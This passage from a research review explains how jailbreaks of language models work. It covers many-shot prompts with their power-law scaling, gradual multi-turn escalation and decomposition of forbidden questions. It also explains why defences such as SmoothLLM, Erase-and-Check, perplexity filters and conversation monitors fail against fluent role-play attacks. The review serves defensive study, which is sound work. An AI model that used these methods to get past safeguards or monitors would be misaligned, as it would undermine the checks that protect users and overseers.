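The researchers tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. This lowered accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Searching with gradients was less reliable because the loss had many local peaks where the search got stuck. Training against small pixel changes did not make classifiers robust to rotation. A developer who knew these results would have had good reason to doubt that robustness to small edits would carry over to a Base64 request.

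Training on the transformations helped. For each training picture, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. At test time, the classifier labelled several randomly transformed copies and chose the most common label. With both methods, it kept 56% accuracy on ImageNet against the grid search, compared with 34% for a network trained only on random rotations and shifts.

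Developers can treat a known encoding or a change of tense in the same way, as the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, and they have begun to do this for languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), two recent guard models, which check messages for harmful content, are said to cover 17 and 119 languages. Much of their training data is machine-translated from English. This should help with translated attacks, but the models may still miss the culturally specific requests that caused extra failures in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

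Learning to recognize rotated dogs solves an image classifier's problem with rotation, but a language model that learns to read a new cipher gains the ability that a cipher attack requires. The model becomes safer only if it also refuses harmful requests written in that cipher.

There are also far more possible encodings than rotations and shifts. A grid of 775 points covered the rotations and shifts well enough to find most failures, but there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet alone, and an attacker can replace letters with numbers or whole words instead. Models can now learn such a code within a single prompt, so developers can't train on every code an attacker might use. Refusals that work for unfamiliar codes have to depend on what the model understands the message to mean.

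## Many-shot prompts and multi-turn conversations

A model that can learn an invented code from examples in its prompt can pick up other patterns the same way, such as an assistant answering every question, including harmful ones. An attacker can put hundreds of such examples in one very long prompt, or lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages.

### Learning from examples

Researchers call the underlying ability in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, use translation to explain it. If a prompt lists English words with their French equivalents and ends with a new English word, the model will add its French equivalent. Each example in the prompt is called a "shot". The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

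A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers every forbidden question a user asks, then ends with the attacker's real question. A harmless equivalent would target the film club's chatbot, which is instructed not to reveal endings. The user would send it a hundred made-up exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other films, then ask about a new one.

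Many-shot prompts became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with the extra space. They had a model without safety training write the examples, though a person could also write them by hand, and sent each invented conversation as a single message. Ordinary chat websites don't let users insert a false history, so the basic attack needs an API, the direct connection programmers use.

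The table gives the share of harmful replies from Claude 2.0, one of Anthropic's models at the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
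| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Some behaviour took far fewer examples; about eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users in more than half of its replies to innocent questions. The judge was also Claude 2.0, guided by a dozen labelled replies, and it matched human labels about 98% of the time. But it only separated refusals from potentially harmful replies, so the table doesn't show how useful the answers were.

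Some members of the team repeated the test with separate software and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. HarmBench's developers had previously tried other attacks on Claude 2.0. The most successful, PAIR, worked on 2% of requests, and their collection of hand-written jailbreaks worked on none.

The examples don't have to cover the subject of the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked about deception, examples that dealt only with discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack, but adding more of them still helped. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the answer to a dangerous question to build a prompt that asks for it.

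### The power law

A success rate reveals little about an attack that almost never works. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model considered particular harmful answers. As the number of examples n increased, the results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets its starting level, α determines how quickly it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows.

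Suppose C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, the negative log-probability is 4, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. With 16 examples, it is 4 × 16^(−0.5) = 1, and the probability is e⁻¹, or 37%. With 64 examples, it is 0.5, and the probability is 61%. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability.

If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's intercept (its height at n = 1), and α determines its slope. A defence can raise the line or flatten it, and the two have very different effects on long prompts. The next table continues the invented example.

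| Examples | No defence (C = 4, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 4, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7.1% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |

Doubling C looks excellent in a test with a single example, but the attacker can cancel the effect by using four times as many examples. With the flatter slope, the attacker would need 4¹⁰ examples, or about a million, to reach 37%. Raising K would also help, because if K were 1, no number of examples could push the typical probability above 37%.

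In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed power laws too. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples, in which case it would be hard to prevent the attack without damaging that learning.

They also worked out a simplified case in which a power law must appear. In it, part of the model turns each example into a vector and averages the n vectors. The average of n random vectors typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To a first approximation, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average effect depends on the squared error, which is proportional to 1/n. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They left open whether real models work this way.

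Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples. Small models may follow the law less closely. *PANDAS* (2025), a study of open models with about eight billion parameters, found no consistent improvement as the number of examples increased. The researchers suggest that models of this size use very long prompts less effectively.

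### Training against long prompts

Ordinary safety training made harmful replies to short prompts less likely, but additional examples still helped the attacker as much as before. Anil and colleagues then tried training aimed at the attack itself. They trained a model on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, pairing each prompt with a harmless reply, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The result was the same. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a second model scores them, didn't change it either.

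A higher intercept may be enough for a model with a short context window, but an attacker can lower it again by adding another jailbreak. Anil and colleagues combined the examples with an instruction to begin the answer agreeably, which is one of the competing-objectives attacks from Wei and colleagues. This made harmful replies more likely at every length they tested. An optimized suffix had a large effect on a prompt with no examples but a much smaller one on long prompts, perhaps because the search had fitted it to a particular position in the text.

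Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from training. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. They then attacked the model with 48 examples and had two other language models judge the replies. The share of acceptable replies rose from 3–4% to 97–100% on the test with insults, and from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions.

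The slope also changed, so that on three of four test sets extra examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely, and on the fourth they had only a small effect. The trained model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, and it wrongly refused fewer innocent requests than before. The main drawback was that the judges preferred the original model's replies in long everyday conversations.

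Ackerman and Panickssery credit the improvement to training prompts in which they varied the labels that mark who is speaking. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with as many as 49 or 65 examples, depending on the data, and tested with no more than 48, so their tests stayed within the lengths seen in training. Training had similarly protected image classifiers inside the perturbation budget and much less outside it. On one test set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that their model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or some 32,000 tokens, which is four times the window they used.

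### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A developer can also alter the incoming text instead of the model. Anil and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on prompts with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate only to 54%. Warning the model before and after the prompt that the question might be a trick lowered it to 2%. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the warning would cause the model to refuse.

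Another defense is to delete the labels that make part of a user's message look like the assistant's words, but attackers can invent new ones. Against Ackerman and Panickssery's untrained Llama model, this workaround mostly failed on harmful questions, but the model still gave unacceptable replies to more than half of the prompts designed to draw insults. On Claude 2.0, unusual labels left the slope unchanged and, if anything, made the attack stronger. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble understanding the new labels. If so, it was protected in the same way GPT-3.5 was against Base64, and a more capable model would lose that protection.

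Anthropic also says in its announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that it had warned other developers in advance and put mitigations in place on its own systems. The experiments described here used models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Is the number of examples a budget?

Many-shot jailbreaking looks more like the small-perturbation problem than role-play jailbreaks do. A developer can limit the number of examples in a prompt, and the power law shows how the attack improves as that limit rises. Similarly, a graph of a classifier's accuracy against ε shows how accuracy changes as larger perturbations are allowed.

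But the attack is still semantic by Pratap and colleagues' definition, because the text is fluent and has no compact string to delete. In the invented case above, removing one of the 256 examples would lower the typical probability of a harmful answer from 77.9% to 77.8%. Removing 64 would lower it to about 75%.

Researchers kept ε small mainly so that the old label stayed correct. A limit on the number of examples doesn't serve that purpose, because refusal is the correct response to a harmful request however many examples the prompt contains. The problem itself therefore gives no basis for choosing the limit.

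A developer would have to choose the limit for practical reasons. Examples in the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used averaged roughly 340 tokens. At that length, a window of 4,000 tokens holds about 12 examples and a window of a million holds about 2,900. A short window would prevent the longest attacks, but it would also prevent people from giving the model a whole book or a large program to read. Limiting only the number of dialogue examples would interfere less with these uses, but the software would have to recognize the examples, and attackers can change the format of the examples.

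Many-shot attacks may depend more on the length of the prompt than on the number of examples. In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, prompts with more examples were also longer. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) separated the two by varying the number of examples within prompts of the same length. Success depended mostly on length and rose sharply near 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens. Capping the number of examples would do little against an attack that relies on length.

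Using only a few examples doesn't make the attack hard to notice either, since anyone who reads a prompt with eight invented exchanges can see them. A developer might reasonably want to cap the number of examples to limit the attacker's resources, but such a cap is unrelated to the imperceptibility assumption.

### Escalation and decomposition

A many-shot prompt contains a fabricated conversation. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker instead has a real conversation with the model, in which each message may be acceptable by itself and the harm comes from the sequence.

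One form is gradual escalation, in which the user begins with a general question and makes each new request a small extension of the model's last answer. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described an attack of this kind in 2024 and called it Crescendo. A user of the film club's chatbot might ask about the film's themes, then about how the main character changes, and then about the scene in which that change is complete.

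In-context learning may contribute to this. Once the model has given a slightly revealing answer, that answer becomes part of the input for its next one, much like an example in a many-shot prompt, except that the model wrote it.

The other form is decomposition, where the user splits a forbidden question into parts that look innocent. Suppose the film has eight possible endings. Three yes-or-no questions can identify the right one if each halves the possibilities. For example, the user might ask whether the sister appears in the sequel, whether the house is sold and whether the trial takes place. The answers reveal the ending only when combined. The user could also ask each question in a separate conversation, so software that examines one conversation at a time might miss the connection.

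### A test with human attackers

The best-known evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Developers had reported that several new defences stopped nearly all automated attacks, but most of these attacks used only one message. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, therefore hired experienced red teamers to hold conversations with the defended models.

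They tested four defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model. Three of them, called RR, LAT and CYGNET, act on the model's internal activity, and the fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The red teamers worked through a chat window. They couldn't see the model's internal workings, begin its replies for it or edit earlier ones, but they could choose among three settings for how random its answers were.

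The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. A red teamer had up to 30 minutes for each one. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started over without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked the apparent successes, and when the reviewer rejected one, a third person could try. GPT-4o then checked the replies that the human reviewers had accepted, and it rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

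The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In the third column of the table, a request counts as a success if any of the six worked.

| Defence | People | Any automated attack | GCG | PAIR | Average time per successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 12.6 minutes |
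| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

Li and colleagues warn against comparing CYGNET's automated results directly with the human result, because the automated results come from CYGNET's developers, who may have given the model different standing instructions. The figures for RR and LAT are easier to compare. Automated attacks succeeded at similar rates against both, 8.3% for RR and 10.0% for LAT, but people succeeded about 24 percentage points more often against LAT than against RR. A low success rate for automated attacks was therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would resist people.

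The red teamers also attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process called "unlearning". They spent 240 hours on 43 questions, with no time limit per question. Their success rate at recovering the knowledge was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They did worse than on the HarmBench requests, and Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need relevant training for such technical subjects.

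The study shows that these defences were much weaker than their published scores implied, but not how much of the difference came from using several turns. The human attacks differed from the automated ones in at least three ways: people wrote them, they could span several messages, and the red teamers could keep trying for half an hour. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but the red teamers had no reason to limit themselves to one. Li and colleagues suggest testing human red teamers with a one-turn limit as future work. They also say that their results don't prove human red teaming is better than automated attacks, partly because it costs far more.

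### Conversation or repetition?

A person who talks to a model for half an hour gets many chances to succeed. Some of the red teamers said they had to restart or go back to an earlier point after the model refused. *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025) argues that repeated attempts explain most of the success of multi-turn attacks. If so, an attacker would do about as well by sending separate single messages.

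Published comparisons often can't rule this out. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. The researchers attribute the increase to gradual steering and to the weakening of the model's defences over a long exchange. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 88%

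of cases, without any steering.

This doesn't prove the opposite either, because some requests are harder than others. If the model always answered 35% of the requests and never answered the rest, five attempts would still yield 35%. Repetition alone could therefore produce any result from 35% to 88%, depending on how difficulty varies. Measuring its effect would require sending five separate messages for each request and comparing the result with that of a five-turn conversation.

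Repeated jailbreak attempts suggest that some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which Hughes and colleagues made many independent attempts at each harmful request. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, the same general form that Anil and colleagues found for examples in a prompt. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, this quantity would fall much faster, roughly exponentially.

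The average success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. After ten attempts, the average success rate is about 55%. If every request had the average chance of 25.5%, the rate would be 95%. The mixed rate is lower because the easy requests succeed almost immediately, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts.

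It is also hard to equalize the number of attempts without changing something else. Nguyen and colleagues examined one method that asked for a single answer per request and another that ran five searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 answers. They changed both methods so that each could produce at most five answers. This also reduced the second method from five searches to one, and they point out that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of answers.

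*MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a similar problem for conversations. Researchers usually present a multi-turn attack as a package that includes a way of writing messages, rules for when to retry and a maximum number of turns. If one package succeeds more often than another, it may have better messages or better rules, or it may allow more tries. Comparing whole packages therefore can't show how much repetition contributes.

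The Wharton experiments with newer models provide separate evidence that earlier messages can matter. Their most effective technique was to get an answer to an easier, related question first. Repeated attempts can't easily explain this result, because the researchers measured how often individual conversations succeeded, not whether at least one of several did. However, they tested only borderline requests, which the models sometimes granted anyway.

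### No single input to measure

In the small-perturbation model, the attacker chooses one change δ to one clean input x. In a conversation, the attacker chooses each message after reading the replies so far:

uₜ = π(u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

Here uₜ is the user's message at turn t, the r terms are the model's earlier replies, and π is the attacker's strategy for choosing the next message. The attack is the strategy, which can produce different messages each time because the model's replies vary. *MT-JailBench* similarly describes a multi-turn attack as a sequence of decisions, including when to change direction and when to stop.

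Projected gradient descent also takes several steps, using the gradient at each one to adjust the picture. But the classifier keeps no record of those steps, so its decision depends only on the final picture, whose distance from the original can be measured. In a conversation, the earlier messages stay in the text that the model reads and affect its next reply.

Measuring each message separately doesn't solve the problem. If the model should answer every message when considered separately, each one is at distance zero from an acceptable input. A certificate for small changes to each message would not guarantee anything about their combined effect.

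Software joins the whole conversation into a single text before the model writes each reply. That text could serve as the input, but it has no obvious clean version to measure changes from. The plain harmful request is one candidate, but a conversation of ten messages may never contain that request and will be far from it by any count of changed words. The model also wrote about half of the text, so two models under the same attack would receive different inputs. And the correct reply to a final message such as "What happens next?" depends entirely on the earlier messages.

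Decomposition is even harder to fit into the older model. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong answer to some input. In the example with eight endings, the chatbot can answer all three questions as it should, and the user still learns how the film ends.

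## Defences that assume a small or odd-looking attack

Research on images offered two ways to defend against the optimized suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. A defender can set a maximum suffix length in tokens and try to prove a guarantee that covers every attack within that limit. Software can also search prompts for improbable text, because the suffixes look strange. Several early chatbot defences relied on the attack being either short or odd-looking, but a typical role-play prompt is a long passage of ordinary prose.

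Older certificates for text often covered only synonym swaps and other minor edits. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) no longer assumed that the perturbation was imperceptible, because a suffix is easy to see and can be longer than the request it follows. They still limited the size of the perturbation.

### Random edits and a vote

In randomized smoothing, a method from image research, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label wins. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change to the picture below a certain size would alter the result. Robey, Wong and colleagues adapted the method to chatbots in *SmoothLLM* (2023) after noticing that small changes to a GCG suffix can stop it from working. The suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but randomly changing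 10% of their characters could cut these rates to less than 1%.

SmoothLLM works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, replace a randomly chosen share q of the characters. (Other versions insert characters or overwrite one continuous block.)
3. Get the model's reply to every copy, and have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Return a reply from the majority side, with a tie counting as safe.

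The guarantee depends on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. The probability of a safe reply is then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8, but only 3.3% of the time when α = 0.2. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only if random edits stop the attack in most copies.

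SmoothLLM's formula gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate for an image classifier, which covers every attack within the budget. The formula covers only attacks that fail when a few characters change, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't. A role-play story keeps its meaning when some words are misspelled, so α may be close to zero for it.

The defence had some effect on fluent attacks. It halved the success rate of PAIR, which uses one language model to jailbreak another, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The formula doesn't explain these results, since PAIR rewrites the whole request and adds no suffix.

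SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Changing more characters makes a suffix less likely to work but also makes an ordinary question harder to read.

### Deleting the suffix

Kumar and colleagues put a safety filter in front of the chatbot and protected the filter against suffixes. Their method, Erase-and-Check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token deleted, its last two tokens deleted, and so on, up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

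For a harmful prompt P and a suffix s, the guarantee is

E[EC(P + s)] ≥ E[F(P)] for every s of at most d tokens

F is 1 if the filter flags a text and 0 otherwise, EC is 1 if Erase-and-Check blocks it, and E is the average over a set of harmful prompts. The guarantee holds because, if the suffix has j tokens and j is no larger than d, deleting those j tokens leaves exactly P, which the filter then checks. It therefore depends on the suffix fitting within d tokens and on the filter flagging the request without it.

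Suppose the film club's chatbot has a filter that flags direct questions about endings, and that a few nonsense words can confuse it. Let d be 4 and count each word as one token.

| Words deleted | Question with a suffix | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How does the film end lamp seven ordinary (not flagged) | You are the hero, now an old man. Tell your grandson how it all turned out (not flagged) |
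| 1 | How does the film end lamp seven (not flagged) | … Tell your grandson how it all turned (not flagged) |
| 2 | How does the film end lamp (not flagged) | … Tell your grandson how it all (not flagged) |
| 3 | How does the film end (**flagged**) | … Tell your grandson how it (not flagged) |
| 4 | Already blocked | … Tell your grandson how (not flagged) |

Erase-and-Check recovers the plain question in the middle column. The role-play doesn't contain that question, so deleting words only shortens the story. If we treat the entire role-play as P, with an empty suffix, the guarantee holds, but it means only that Erase-and-Check will catch the role-play at least as often as the filter alone would.

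The method works well against suffixes. Kumar and colleagues tested it with two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, recognized 92% of the AdvBench requests, and a small classifier they trained for the task recognized all 120 requests in its test set. These figures are also the certified accuracies, so the researchers could calculate them without running any attacks. Without the deletions, suffixes of only 12 tokens, found by search, reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero.

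Erase-and-Check certifies only that a harmful prompt won't pass as harmless. An image certificate has to rule out any change of label, but attackers are unlikely to try to get a chatbot to refuse a harmless question. The method can therefore block a prompt if even one version is flagged, which lets it certify longer suffixes. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could not certify suffixes longer than half of d. They still had to check that the method didn't block too many harmless prompts. It accepted at least 97% of 520 harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and at least 98% of 120 with the small classifier.

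A defender could try to cover role-plays by allowing deletions anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer two methods that do this, one that deletes a single block from any position and a more general one that deletes any set of up to d tokens. For an average AdvBench request of about 16 tokens with a 20-token attack added, the basic method checks 20 shortened prompts, the block method about 700 and the general method about 55 billion. Even with d = 6, the general method took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier.

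The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens. If 16 of those tokens were the plain request, there would be about 3 × 10³⁰ ways to choose which 16 to keep, too many to check in a reasonable time. Deleting words can also turn a harmless text into a forbidden one. "Please don't tell me how the film ends" becomes a request for the ending when the software removes "don't". This will happen more often as the deletion budget grows.

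### Looking for improbable text

A perplexity filter calculates how improbable a prompt is to a language model and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. It doesn't need to assume where in the prompt the attack is. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed one such filter and, according to *Breaking the Assumptions*, found that a threshold near 1,000 worked best for GCG strings. They added a second classifier that used perplexity and prompt length to reduce false alarms.

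Averaging over the whole prompt can hide an odd suffix. Suppose 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and the next 20 tokens have a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

exp( (180 · ln 20 + 20 · ln 10,000) / 200 ) ≈ 37

This is far below 1,000. Measuring a short window of text at a time solves the problem, because a window that contains only the suffix would score 10,000.

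Measuring perplexity in windows doesn't help against a fluent jailbreak, because no part of it is improbable. Alon and Kamfonas noted that their method fails on prompts written by people. In tests by Robey and colleagues, a perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks but reduced PAIR's success by only 32%, while SmoothLLM reduced it by 60%.

### Rewriting prompts and monitoring conversations

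Later defences tried to stop attacks that survive a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a version of SmoothLLM that replaces random edits with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. A trained network chooses which kind of rewrite to apply. The developers report that it balanced safety and usefulness better than other defences in tests with three models and three attacks.

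A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a prompt should also preserve a semantic jailbreak. It may even create one, because the available rewrites include changing the verb tense, the kind of change used as the attack in the past-tense experiments.

A related method, self-denoised smoothing, hides some of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote over several restored copies. This may remove a nonsense suffix, because the model fills the gaps with ordinary words. But a role-play is easier to restore, because the visible text gives strong clues to the hidden words.

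Conversation monitors address attacks that spread a request over several messages. After every turn, a monitor checks the conversation so far and either stops it or lets it continue. One such monitor had a reported success rate of 93% on a test set of decomposed requests.

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, how to notice quickly that a stream of measurements has changed. One standard solution, the CUSUM rule, keeps a running total:

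Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ measures how much more likely turn i is under an attack than in a normal conversation, and the monitor raises an alarm once G reaches a threshold h. If h is 3 and every turn scores 1, the alarm goes off on the third turn. If four turns score −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4, G never rises above 0.4. The rule detects a change about as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the scores tend to be negative in normal conversations and positive during an attack. They may not tend to be positive when the attack is a decomposed request.

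### An audit with jailbreaks from the internet

Pratap and colleagues tested all six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*. For each one, they identified the assumption it depends on and predicted the results they would expect if semantic jailbreaks violated that assumption. They say they fixed these predictions before seeing the data. For example, they expected that deletion depth would make no difference to Erase-and-Check, and that attack success rates with SmoothLLM would be no lower than without a defence.

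The researchers ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on their own workstation. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, Discord and academic papers. They tested the conversation monitor separately with four-turn attacks. Some tests used several settings or repeated runs, which brought the total to 13,800 records. A safety classifier judged the replies, and three people checked a sample of its decisions.

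The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. The last column is not comparable with the others because it uses the four-turn attacks.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter | Monitor, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21.0 |
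| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| **Mean** | **13.33** | **15.17** | **13.16** | **10.66** | **16.00** | **11.53** | **42.10** |

None of the five single-turn defences changed the average by more than 2.7 percentage points. For Erase-and-Check, the researchers deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. Deleting 50% removed 198 tokens on average. The success rate was 13.16% at all three settings. Each prompt's shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe, as the researchers had predicted for an attack that isn't concentrated in one place.

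The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, so all 346 successful jailbreaks passed through it. The attacks were as probable as harmless prompts, and sometimes more probable, so no threshold could separate the two.

The monitor observed 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. It raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the failed ones. Alarms also weren't consistently more frequent for the models that were easier to jailbreak. Gemma triggered the most alarms, although attacks on it succeeded much less often than attacks on DeepSeek-R1.

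The prediction for self-denoised smoothing was less accurate. Pratap and colleagues expected the model to rebuild the attack, but the method halved the attack's success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%. This is the largest change in the single-turn tests and is very unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that hiding 30% of the tokens sometimes removes enough of a role-play to weaken it. The rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%, but this could be due to chance.

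### Weaknesses of the audit

Without a defence, four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt, so all 80 successful attacks were on Granite and Phi-4. A defence can't lower a success rate that is already zero, so two-thirds of the single-turn data could show harm from a defence but no benefit. The averages therefore mostly reflect Granite and Phi-4.

Pratap and colleagues warn that defences can make models less safe, because attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Five of those 11 involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter. As their inventors describe them, both defences either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so they cannot make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. Either the models' replies varied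 considerably between runs or the audit's version of the defence works differently from the one its inventors describe.

The audit also counts 91 jailbreaks that Erase-and-Check missed even though every shortened version was unsafe. Under the published rule, the filter blocks a prompt if it flags even one version. The audit may therefore have tested a different variant of the filter, or it may use "unsafe" to mean something other than the filter's verdict.

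The best evidence of harm is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, which would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But this was one of 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. Phi-4's rate changed almost as much under a perplexity filter that reportedly detected nothing, falling by 13 points. According to the audit, a related rule removed 803 records, which might explain part of the fall. The harm is still plausible. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos weaken refusals that a model learned from clean text, and Shen and colleagues had found that typos made old jailbreaks work again on GPT-3.5. More runs with different numbers of edits would test this.

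The monitor's poor result may be weak evidence about the monitor that inspired it. The original developers didn't specify how to add up evidence over several turns, so the auditors chose the CUSUM rule themselves. Half of the conversations also used a keyword scorer, which is easy to avoid with polite language, and the audit doesn't report the two halves separately. The auditors ran no four-turn test without a monitor, so the 42.1% success rate doesn't show whether monitoring helped. However, all four models that had refused every single-message prompt complied in some of the longer conversations, so refusing single messages is a poor guide to how a model behaves over several turns.

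The perplexity test also differed from the original because it used a ratio to compare groups of ten tokens instead of applying the published threshold near 1,000. This difference probably matters less, because the filter's inventors had already acknowledged that the filter fails on human-written prompts.

The attackers in the audit didn't know which defence they faced and didn't adapt to it. This favours the defences, which makes their failures more convincing and their few improvements less so. The audit also classes some fluent automated attacks as "token-level", including PAIR and AutoDAN, although Kumar and colleagues note that AutoDAN's natural-looking text can get past perplexity filters. The results for circulating human-written prompts therefore don't show how the defences perform against every fluent attack.

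The audit is a preprint, and its exact percentages need confirmation. Its main argument depends less on those figures, because the guarantees for SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check hold only under stated conditions, and it is clear from the definitions that a typical role-play prompt doesn't meet them.

### A budget based on word pairs

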